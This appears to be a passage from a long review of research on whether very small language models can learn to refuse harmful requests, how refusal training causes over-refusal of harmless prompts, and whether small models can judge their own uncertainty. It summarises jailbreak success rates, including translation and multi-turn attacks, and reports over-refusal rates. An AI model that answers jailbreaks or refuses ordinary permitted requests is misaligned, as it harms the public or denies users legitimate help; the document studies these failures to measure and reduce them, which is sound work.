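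Yi and colleagues found the same thing when they read the replies of TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama, which have 1 to 1.4 billion parameters. Under some jailbreaks, these models produced meaningless phrases instead of refusals. When Wang and colleagues translated the harmful questions into Bengali and Swahili, attack success was very low in many of the models that officially support only English. They attribute this to the models' inability to write coherent text in those languages.

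These failures distort any average over attack types. Gemma 3 270M has the lowest average attack success rate of all 59 models, at 20.1%. It gave no harmful answers on two of the jailbreaks, while Gemma 3 1B gave them 87% and 93% of the time. The smaller model may have refused, or it may not have understood the prompts. Its attack success rate on direct requests is better, though still indirect, evidence that it refuses, because direct requests are easy to follow and the model follows simple instructions fairly well.

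The near-zero correlation between size and average attack success therefore combines opposing effects. Larger models may recognize more harmful requests but also understand more of the jailbreaks. If a model resists a jailbreak only because it doesn't understand it, an app developer can't rely on that protection, which disappears as soon as the model improves and does nothing against a user who asks directly. Such resistance is also weak evidence that the model learned anything from its safety training.

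Yi and colleagues' own figures give little support to their claim that larger models resist jailbreaks better. Average attack success in their Qwen2.5 models rises with size, from 34.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.9% at 1.5 billion and 50.4% at 3 billion. In Llama 3.2 it rises from 7.4% at 1 billion to 23.5% at 3 billion. Across all 13 small models, the ordinary correlation between size and average jailbreak success is about +0.2, which slightly favors the smaller models and could easily be chance. Two older Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, do better than most of the small models, with attack success of 22.3% and 21.0%.

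### The suggested threshold at 4 billion parameters

Deniz and colleagues make the strongest case for a minimum size. They ran 121 models through 46 tests in nine areas, scored each area from 0 to 100 (higher is better), and averaged the nine scores. In nearly all of the tests, each model answered each prompt once, with random sampling turned off. Some tests came with their own specialized judges, and a 120-billion-parameter model scored the rest. A second general judge produced almost identical scores.

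In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then gains only 2.9 points up to 27 billion. The researchers describe a similar leveling off in other families and base their suggested minimum on it.

But only three of the nine areas are about refusal: safety alignment (safe replies to harmful prompts), jailbreak robustness and over-refusal. The others include factual accuracy, code security, privacy and fairness. The three refusal areas account for 4.9 of the 14.4 points that Qwen3.5 gains between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The other 9.5 points come from areas such as factual accuracy, whose own score rose by 37 points. Most of the overall gain could therefore come from better factual accuracy and more secure code.

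The next table shows the overall score alongside the scores for factual accuracy and two of the areas that concern refusal. Deniz and colleagues group several Llama releases into one family.

| Model | Overall | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 54.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 63.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 98.6 | 68.8 |
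| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 53.5 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 67.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 94.3 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 47.8 | 72.1 |

Factual accuracy rises with model size in all three families, but safety alignment does not rise with size in any of them. The one very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, scored 94.8 on safety alignment, about ten points more than Qwen3.5-4B. The larger model scored 98 or higher on seven of the nine safety alignment tests, but scores of 41.0 and 29.5 on the other two, one of which measures toxic language in the reply, lowered its average. Its lower average therefore doesn't mean that it refuses less. The very small model's high score also calls for some caution, because several of the judges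 label replies only as safe or unsafe and would pass nonsense as safe.

The best evidence for a size threshold is jailbreak robustness in Qwen3.5, which jumps from 62.8 at 2 billion parameters to 98.6 at 4 billion and then stays near 99. The larger models' higher scores cannot come from failing to understand the jailbreaks, because they understand more than the smaller ones. Yet Gemma 3 shows no rise, and the Llama models become easier to jailbreak as they grow. These results count against 4 billion parameters as a general requirement for resisting jailbreaks, since models well above that size should then have an advantage in every family.

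A sudden change between two neighboring sizes could also mean that Alibaba trained or configured its smallest models differently. Deniz and colleagues say that the models in each family share the same training after pretraining, which would rule this out, but for the Qwen models they cite the technical report on Qwen3, the previous generation. Their results across model sizes therefore don't show whether the change comes from a lack of capacity or from a difference in training or configuration.

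Even the larger models refuse unevenly. On average, a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test differ by 47 points. Deniz and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the risks in its training examples without learning what they have in common. They attribute this weakness to models below 4 billion parameters, but it evidently persists above that threshold.

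### What later training adds and removes

The most direct evidence that training affects refusal comes from models that differ by a single training stage. Wang and colleagues compared models that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had preference training by DPO. In most cases the DPO versions were easier to attack, by 10 to 40 percentage points.

In MiniCPM-2B, which has 2.4 billion parameters, harmful answers to direct requests rose from 13 of 70 to 32 of 70 after DPO. That is an increase of 27 points, with a sampling error of about 15 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Model size did not change, so it cannot explain the increase. Results in the other comparisons were mixed. In H2O-Danube 1.8B, the success rate of one type of jailbreak rose from 39% to 70%, but that of direct requests stayed at about 60%. In the next version of that model, DPO made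 the multi-turn jailbreak less successful.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and included too few refusals. Qi and colleagues' findings make this plausible. If the decision to refuse depends on the first few words of a response, a modest shift toward openings such as "Sure" could undo much of the earlier training. Wang and colleagues could not confirm this because they had only the finished models, not the developers' preference data.

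None of these pairs includes a very small model, so they don't show whether DPO weakens refusal in the same way at 270 million parameters. It could do so more easily if a smaller network keeps its skills less separate. But Wang and colleagues propose a cause in the data, which a developer could correct at any model size by adding preference pairs in which the refusal is the better reply.

Training can also strengthen refusal, and a little evidence for this comes from below 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues further trained three weak models, including H2O-Danube3-500M, against one type of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 58% to 10%, although the multi-turn jailbreak worked about as well as before. They don't report how many harmless requests the retrained models refused, which matters because a model that refuses almost everything would also have a low attack success rate.

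### What a controlled test would hold fixed

In nearly all the comparisons between finished models, size and training vary together. An experimenter would have to change one at a time.

A test would start with base models of several sizes, from perhaps 100 million to 5 billion parameters, that share an architecture and training text. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released such a family, called Pythia, in 2023. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. They are dated now, but they show that the design is feasible.

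The experimenter would then train each model on the same safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and similar-looking harmless requests with helpful answers. The experimenter would repeat this with different amounts of data, including none, and with several random starting points. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, should be chosen separately for each model size, because a single rate could put some models at a disadvantage.

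Larger models learn more from the same text, so a small model and a large one trained on it would not be equally capable. To separate the effect of size from that of ability, an experimenter could train the small model for longer and stop the large one early so that their scores on a general test match, then compare their refusals.

The scoring would need at least three labels: refusal, harmful answer and neither. People should check a sample of the labels, especially for the smallest models. Seventy questions would be too few. The experimenter would need about 230 harmful requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 13% and 23%. They would also need a similar number of harmless requests to catch a model that refuses everything.

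Some of the harmful requests should come from categories missing from the safety examples. If capacity is the limit, very small models should catch up with larger ones on the familiar categories as the number of examples grows, but still lag on the unfamiliar ones. If training is the limit, a broader set of examples should also close most of the gap on the unfamiliar categories.

The experimenter could also ask each model to label requests as harmful or harmless, separately from answering them. A model that labels requests correctly and still answers the harmful ones has learned to recognize harm but not to decline, and more refusal examples may fix that. If a model can't label requests correctly, more refusal examples would mostly teach it to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

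## Whether refusing harmful requests costs usefulness

Safety training can make a model less useful by reducing some of its general ability or by making it refuse harmless requests. A developer who adds refusal examples to a very small model has to check for both problems, because either can occur even when the attack success rate falls.

### Loss of general ability

The worry that safety training makes small models less capable goes back to 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used RLHF on models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, then gave them standard tests of knowledge and language. The smaller models did worse than before the training, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

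Some of this evidence comes from very small models. But their training taught helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the loss came from learning to refuse. Anthropic had also trained these models on far less text than developers use today, so the small ones had less ability to begin with.

Newer results are more encouraging. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Fine-tuning four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on plain refusals changed their average scores on four math and science tests by −4.7, −1.5, −0.2 and +1.9 points. Their own method, which uses reinforcement learning, raised the average in all four models. It also maintained or improved the average in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

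A model with 0.6 billion parameters can go through safety training without scoring worse on math and science tests. Those tests don't cover writing or everyday knowledge, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the rest of the model can change. The losses that Shi and colleagues describe in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters may therefore depend on the training method as well as on size.

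### How refusal training causes over-refusal

Suppose a training example asks the model to "explain the steps" for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office, and the reply is a refusal. The example doesn't show that the model should refuse because of the breaking in and the stealing, rather than the filing cabinet, the documents, the office or the phrase "explain the steps". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts "refusal triggers".

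To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful training requests harmless while keeping everything else the same. One rewritten request asked how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. They then made three looser versions of each request, and the last version of this one asked only about obtaining documents safely from an office. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which someone had modified to remove its refusals, declined these harmless requests before and after new safety training.

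| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | 80% of training weight on ordinary helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| General topic only | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, so the last column is better evidence. In that column, the model refused less often as the requests grew less like the training data, but it still refused almost half of the loosest versions.

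Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why the effect spreads. Each training step changes weights that the model also uses for other requests. In simplified form, after a step that teaches the model to refuse request x, the effect on another request x′ is

change in log-probability of refusing x′ ≈ step size × similarity(x′, x) × remaining error on x

Researchers measured the similarity between requests during safety training, counting two requests as similar if a weight change that alters the model's reply to one also alters its reply to the other. They used 25 harmful requests, 25 ordinary ones and 25 from XSTest, a test with 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. The similarity between the harmful requests and the XSTest prompts started high and hardly changed. Ordinary safety training had taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two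 groups apart. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability of refusing even to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during training.

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that contain a particular word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on replies to 256 harmful requests. The replies explained what was wrong with the request, but included an apology or a statement such as "I can't help" only when the request contained a chosen word. The researchers trained a separate version of each model for each of five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"), then tested every version on 50 harmless requests per word. In all 20 combinations of model and word, the version trained with refusal statements for that word answered the fewest harmless requests containing it, or tied for the fewest.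 Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from answering 88% of the harmless "shoot" requests to 72%.

This probably also explains some refusals that users would find insulting. Hasan and Biswas (2026) report in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that the released version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Training sets that teach models to refuse hate speech are bound to mention the groups it targets.

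### A worked example of the trade

Suppose that a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution, and so do those of harmless ones, with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. To let through 5% of harmful requests, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful average. The share of harmless requests that the model refuses is then

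1 − Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The table gives this share for three distances and three levels of strictness.

| Harmful requests let through | d = 4 | d = 3 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 25% | 63% |

Making a model stricter causes it to refuse more harmless requests. Improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones reduces these mistaken refusals without any loss of safety. When Joad and colleagues added a refusal direction to a model's activations, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, so the change made the model stricter.

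The calculation also works in reverse. If researchers report both error rates, the distance that would produce them is

d = z(share of harmful requests handled safely) + z(share of harmless requests answered)

where z is the inverse of Φ. A model that handles 95% of harmful requests safely and answers 91.2% of harmless ones has a d of 1.645 + 1.355 = 3. Real scores need not be normal, and the result depends on how hard the test prompts are, so d is only a rough way to compare models on the same tests.

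### Whether smaller models tell requests apart less well

If very small models have a lower d, they have to refuse more harmless requests to reach the same level of safety. This hypothesis follows from the capacity view, and the best evidence for it comes from Deniz and colleagues. Their over-refusal score averages four tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts on sensitive topics. A higher score means the model refused fewer harmless prompts.

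| Family | Smallest model | Middle sizes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 69.0 (0.8B) | 72.9 (2B), 78.5 (4B), 79.6 (27B) | 79.0 (122B) |
| Gemma 3 | 84.3 (1B) | 90.0 (4B), 93.1 (12B) | 94.6 (27B) |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.3 | 81.9 (1B) | 93.8 (3B) | 94.0 (70B) |

These scores are lowest for the smallest model in every family, unlike the scores for safe replies to harmful prompts. They change little above 4 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 and above 3 billion in Llama. Combining the two kinds of score gives a d of about 2.5 for Gemma 3 1B and 3.1 for Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, d rises from 2.8 at 1 billion parameters to 3.1 at both 3 billion and 70 billion. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the only very small model in the table, has a d of about 2.1. It is hard to compare with the Qwen3.5 models that have 4 billion or more parameters, because two unusual test results lower their safety scores.

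Developers' choices matter at least as much as model size. Gemma 3 1B refused fewer harmless requests than Qwen3.5-27B. Gemma 4 E2B, the basis for the fast version of the next Gemini Nano, scored 69.7 for answering harmless requests, well below Gemma 3 4B's 90.0, but it scored higher for safe replies (97.7 against 93.2). The two models are similarly good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (d of 2.5 and 2.8), so Google seems to have made the newer model stricter.

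These are finished products with different training. Two of the studies above come closer to a controlled comparison because they used the same safety examples for models of several sizes, but their results differ.

After Lu and colleagues added 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary training examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B replied safely to 72% of harmful prompts, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for Llama 3 8B. The smallest model didn't make up for this by answering more harmless requests. Its d was 1.3, versus 2.2 and 2.4 for the larger models. The larger models went through the data four times and the smallest only three, which may account for some of the gap.

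Kim and Kim found that model size, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, had almost no effect on how often models answered harmless requests that look harmful. After training on ordinary refusals, Gemma 2 answered 49% of these requests at 2 billion parameters and 48% at 9 billion. Qwen2.5 answered 48%, 47% and 49% at 3, 7 and 72 billion. None of these models complied with more than 5% of the truly harmful requests.

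The results would be consistent if models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped off somewhere below 2 billion parameters. But this explanation relies heavily on two models, with 1.5 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, and applying it to a model the size of Gemma 3 270M means extrapolating from them.

### How closely safety and over-refusal go together

Across the 121 models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that were more robust to jailbreaks tended to be less willing to answer harmless prompts, a pattern they call a "safety tax". The correlation was −0.39, with a 95% range of −0.54 to −0.20. This accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, so the safest models are not consistently the ones that refuse the most harmless requests. Willingness to answer harmless prompts had a weaker correlation, −0.22, with giving safe replies to harmful ones.

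In an audit of 21 open-weight models published in May 2026, Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. They conclude that you can learn almost nothing about a model's safety from its refusal rate. But with only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so a link as strong as the one Deniz and colleagues report remains possible.

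The models in the audit differ greatly. The table shows their OR-Bench results, with d added. All four have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata, a model built for Hindi, did badly on both. Differences like these weaken any correlation across models, even if making each model stricter would make it less useful. Developers therefore can't use a correlation across finished models to predict how much usefulness a model will lose from extra refusal training.

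Lu and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B through ordinary refusal training and found that it refused more harmless XSTest prompts as it refused more harmful ones. This kind of training therefore does trade some usefulness for safety.

### Training on reasons instead of apologies

The simplest way to reduce refusals of harmless requests is to change only the wording of the training replies. Kim and Kim divided each refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. They trained some models on the full refusals and others on the reasons alone. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on reasons replied that this was illegal and dangerous. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions, while the model trained on full refusals declined.

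The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered. The harmful ones come from a test called MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | Harmless, full refusals | Harmless, reasons only | Harmful, full refusals | Harmful, reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 | 69 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48 | 69 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 71 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 76 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 65 | 2 | 6 |
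| Gemma 2 9B | 48 | 68 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 71 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 76 | 2 | 3 |

Every model answered at least 19 points more of the harmless requests. Harmful answers rose in six of the eight models and fell in none, so the improvement probably came with some loss of safety. In each of the two smallest models, harmful answers rose by 5 points. On this test, most of their gain could come from being less strict rather than from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, their rates of harmful answers changed by only 1 point.

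The wording of the refusals matters more as the number of safety examples grows. When Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 8B on bare refusal statements, it answered 46% of the harmless requests after 256 safety examples but only 18% after 2,048. When they trained it on reasons alone, it answered 65% and 66%.

Fixed openings other than apologies can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 65% to 45%, while using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised it from 40% to 55%. The model can learn to associate certain words in a request with a fixed opening, and Qi and colleagues found that the opening largely determines the rest of the reply.

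Writing a sensible reason might be harder for a 270-million-parameter model than repeating a stock phrase. In the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, reasons shortened to one sentence worked about as well as longer ones, which makes the method more plausible for very small models. A developer who tried it would need a careful judge, since keyword matching would count many of these refusals as harmful answers.

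### Teaching the difference directly

Another approach is to train the model on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues turned their rewritten requests into 248 training examples with helpful answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same refusals plus either these examples or about 22,000 general-purpose ones. With the general-purpose examples, the model refused 96% of grade-school math problems and nearly all of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 1% of the math problems and 59% of the OR-Bench prompts.

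That is a big improvement from little data, but the model had refused only 17% of the OR-Bench prompts before safety training. Attack success also rose, from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8% on three tests of harmful requests. A model with 8 billion parameters surely has the capacity to recognize a math problem, so over-refusal this severe comes from the training data.

Lu and colleagues changed how the model represents requests before teaching it to refuse harmful ones through ordinary safety training. They used contrastive training on 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts to push the two groups apart in the model's middle layers and pull the prompts within each group together. This took under a minute of computing time.

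The next table compares the results with those of safety training alone. The harmless requests come from four tests that the researchers did not use in training.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 88% | 72% → 81% | 1.3 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 88% | 95% → 94% | 2.2 → 2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% → 92% | 93% → 91% | 2.4 → 2.7 |

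The smallest model improved on both measures, which can't happen if the training only moves the threshold. It also gained the most in d, so at least part of its earlier weakness came from training. (Lu and colleagues give two OR-Bench results for this model, 83% and 93%, and the table uses the lower one.) The method also reduced accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science knowledge, from 41% to 38% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45% to 39% in Llama. It requires both groups of prompts in advance, and the model may still refuse a harmless request unlike any of them.

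### Reinforcement learning down to 0.6 billion parameters

The method that Chen and colleagues tested goes below 1 billion parameters. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and learns from how each one's score compares with the group's average. If all the replies are equally unsafe, none is better than average and the model learns nothing about safety. When a model replies safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G replies contains both safe and unsafe ones is

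1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Plain GRPO compares sampled replies to the same request, so the model learns to reply safely only when the sample includes both safe and unsafe replies. With eight replies, the chance of this is 99% if the model replies safely half the time, but only 15% if it does so 2% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the requests it handles worst.

Chen and colleagues solved this by also giving the model a written safe reply to imitate for each harmful prompt. For harmless prompts, they rewarded usefulness and honesty as well as safety, and used a penalty to keep the model's replies close to those it gave before safety training.

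Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 3.2%. Its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, compared with 32% after fine-tuning on plain refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the measures for harmless prompts reduced XSTest refusals from 14.4% to 1.2%.

In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, good training can remove nearly all of the refusals of harmless prompts that XSTest measures. Other tests may show higher refusal rates. In the audit by Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of prompts on XSTest but 11.1% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench.

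The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model are promising but less clear. Chen and colleagues report the average error over three tests of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, XSTest. This average fell at all five model sizes they trained, by 15.6 to 30.4 points. But a 20-point rise in over-refusal would add only 5 points to the average, which a large drop in harmful answers could easily outweigh. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* also reports better safety with competitive helpfulness, but in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. So a very small model can become much safer without losing its reasoning ability, but it is still uncertain whether it would also refuse many more harmless requests.

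## Whether small models can learn to admit what they do not know

Suppose someone asks a phone's assistant who the village doctor in Ellon was in 1911. To answer honestly when it doesn't know the name, the model needs a usable signal of its own uncertainty, meaning some internal difference between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and it has to act on that signal instead of guessing. Limited capacity restricts how many names a model knows. Researchers disagree about whether it also restricts the signal and the ability to act on it.

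Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured how well 14 models that run on companies' servers judge their own knowledge and adjust their behavior accordingly. The 3,000 questions concerned invented people and places, recent events, obscure facts and values that the researchers had removed from a document. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged on 86% of them and GPT-5.4-mini on only 28%. When they did answer, however, GPT-5.4-mini's stated confidence was somewhat closer to its accuracy, with an average error of 37 percentage points against 42 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Across all the models, the study found no reliable link between how often a model held back and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, though 14 models are too few to rule one out. None of them is known to be small enough to run on a phone.

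### How many facts fit in a very small model

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much the models could recall. They found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. For a model the size of Gemma 3 270M, that gives

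270 million × 2 bits = 540 million bits, or 67.5 MB

Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely towns takes about 10 bits, so the model could store at most 54 million such facts. An 8-billion-parameter model could store about 30 times as many.

The real number must be much lower. Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the figure fell to about 1 bit. A fact such as the name of a village doctor may appear online only once. A chatbot's weights also have to store grammar and all its other abilities. If Gemma's lookup table, which contains 170 million of its parameters, holds few facts, the other 100 million parameters could store at most 25 MB.

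### When a guess is worth making

Whether a model should guess depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule with a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

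The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With t = 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.11 points, so the same model has an expected score of about +0.11 and should guess.

Most tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing never lowers a score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train for high scores on such tests teach their models to guess. The effect is worst for models that know little. A model that knows 15 of 100 answers and guesses wrong on the rest scores 15 on an ordinary test, but −70 if each wrong answer loses a point (t = 0.5). It would score 0 if it declined every question.

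### The argument that small models have it easier

Kalai and colleagues also dispute that honesty requires a large model. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To be calibrated, a model only has to know how often it is right on questions of a certain kind. It doesn't need to know the answers.
2. A model that knows nothing about a subject is almost always wrong about it, so recognizing the subject is enough.
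3. A model that knows part of a subject has to separate the questions it can answer from the rest, which is harder.

A small model may recognize its limits more easily than a larger one. OpenAI's summary of the paper gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while one that has learned a little has to estimate how confident to be.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support. It found that models of every size could judge answers more easily when a smaller model had written them. On programming tasks, the small models' answers were nearly always wrong, so predicting failure was trivial.

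However, premise 2 describes total ignorance, and modern very small models are seldom totally ignorant. Liquid AI's 230-million-parameter model, for example, was trained on so much text that it has probably seen most subjects and retained fragments of them. This is the harder case that premise 3 describes. Calibration can also be useless in practice. A model that is right on 15% of questions could state 15% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which answers to trust.

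### Confidence in models of different sizes

People often confuse two measures of confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. A model that gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

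Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with size in almost every case. The models also answered questions and then estimated the probability that their own answer was true, and the larger models did this better in almost all cases.

This is one of the few calibration studies to include a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters. That model is dated, as it was trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 80,000 for Liquid AI's model. The researchers left out smaller models, which did badly on many of their tests.

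*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, September 2026) reached a very different result. It compared five models, from 3 billion parameters upward, on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). Each model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was good. The table shows accuracy followed by AUROC, both in percent, for the paper's simplest method.

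| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 36 / 57 | 35 / 67 | 20 / 65 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48 / 71 | 38 / 67 | 19 / 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 / 73 | 48 / 66 | 31 / 67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 / 51 | 60 / 51 | 40 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 / 71 | 56 / 62 | 42 / 64 |

Accuracy mostly rises with model size, but AUROC doesn't. The 120-billion-parameter model's scores near 50% probably come from the method, because a different method gave the same model 74% on the medical questions. Among the normal cases, the smallest model did worst on TruthfulQA, which is a worrying exception. A small model that has learned a popular myth more firmly than the truth will give the wrong answer confidently.

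Kapikiran and colleagues base their main comparison on the best of nine methods for each model and test. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates every model's scores and can hide differences between models. Even so, there is no sign that ranking collapses at 3 billion parameters.

The two studies can both be right, since one mainly measures calibration and the other ranking. Ranking matters more for abstention, because poor ranking has no simple fix, while a developer can correct poor calibration by testing the model on questions with known answers and finding the confidence level above which it is right often enough.

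Even if a small model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, it can't answer many questions when few of its answers are right. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a developer wants at least half of the answers given to be right. With its best method, the 3-billion-parameter model was right on 19% of the medical questions and had an AUROC of 74%, so it could answer about 9% of them. GPT-4.1 had a lower AUROC, 67%, but was right 45% of the time, so it could answer about 81%.

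Training matters as well as size. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) studied four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at three stages of training. Preference training raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect after RLHF and largely removed it by adjusting the temperature, a single number that controls how spread out a model's probabilities are.

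Confidence that a model states in words is less reliable. The models Moon tested reported near-total confidence in most of their answers, although they were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions. Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to state more realistic figures, which narrowed the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. But two of the three trained copies did this by stating 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers. Although these copies were much better calibrated, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

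In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relationship between size and calibration in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned these models to classify pairs of sentences, so the result is weak evidence about calibration on factual questions. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Parameters | Measure | Effect of size |
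|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 0.8 to 52 billion | Calibration and self-evaluation of pretrained models | Larger models do better |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | 3 to 120 billion, and GPT-4.1 | Ranking of right and wrong answers | No clear effect |
| Rai and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Calibration of fine-tuned classifiers | No consistent effect |
| Moon | Mainly 3 to 8 billion | Stated confidence and decisions to abstain | Not the main question; all were overconfident |

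The direct evidence on models below 1 billion parameters comes from a single 2022 model with comparatively poor calibration. The claim that very small models can rank their answers is inferred from models with 3 billion parameters or more.

### Signals that models fail to act on

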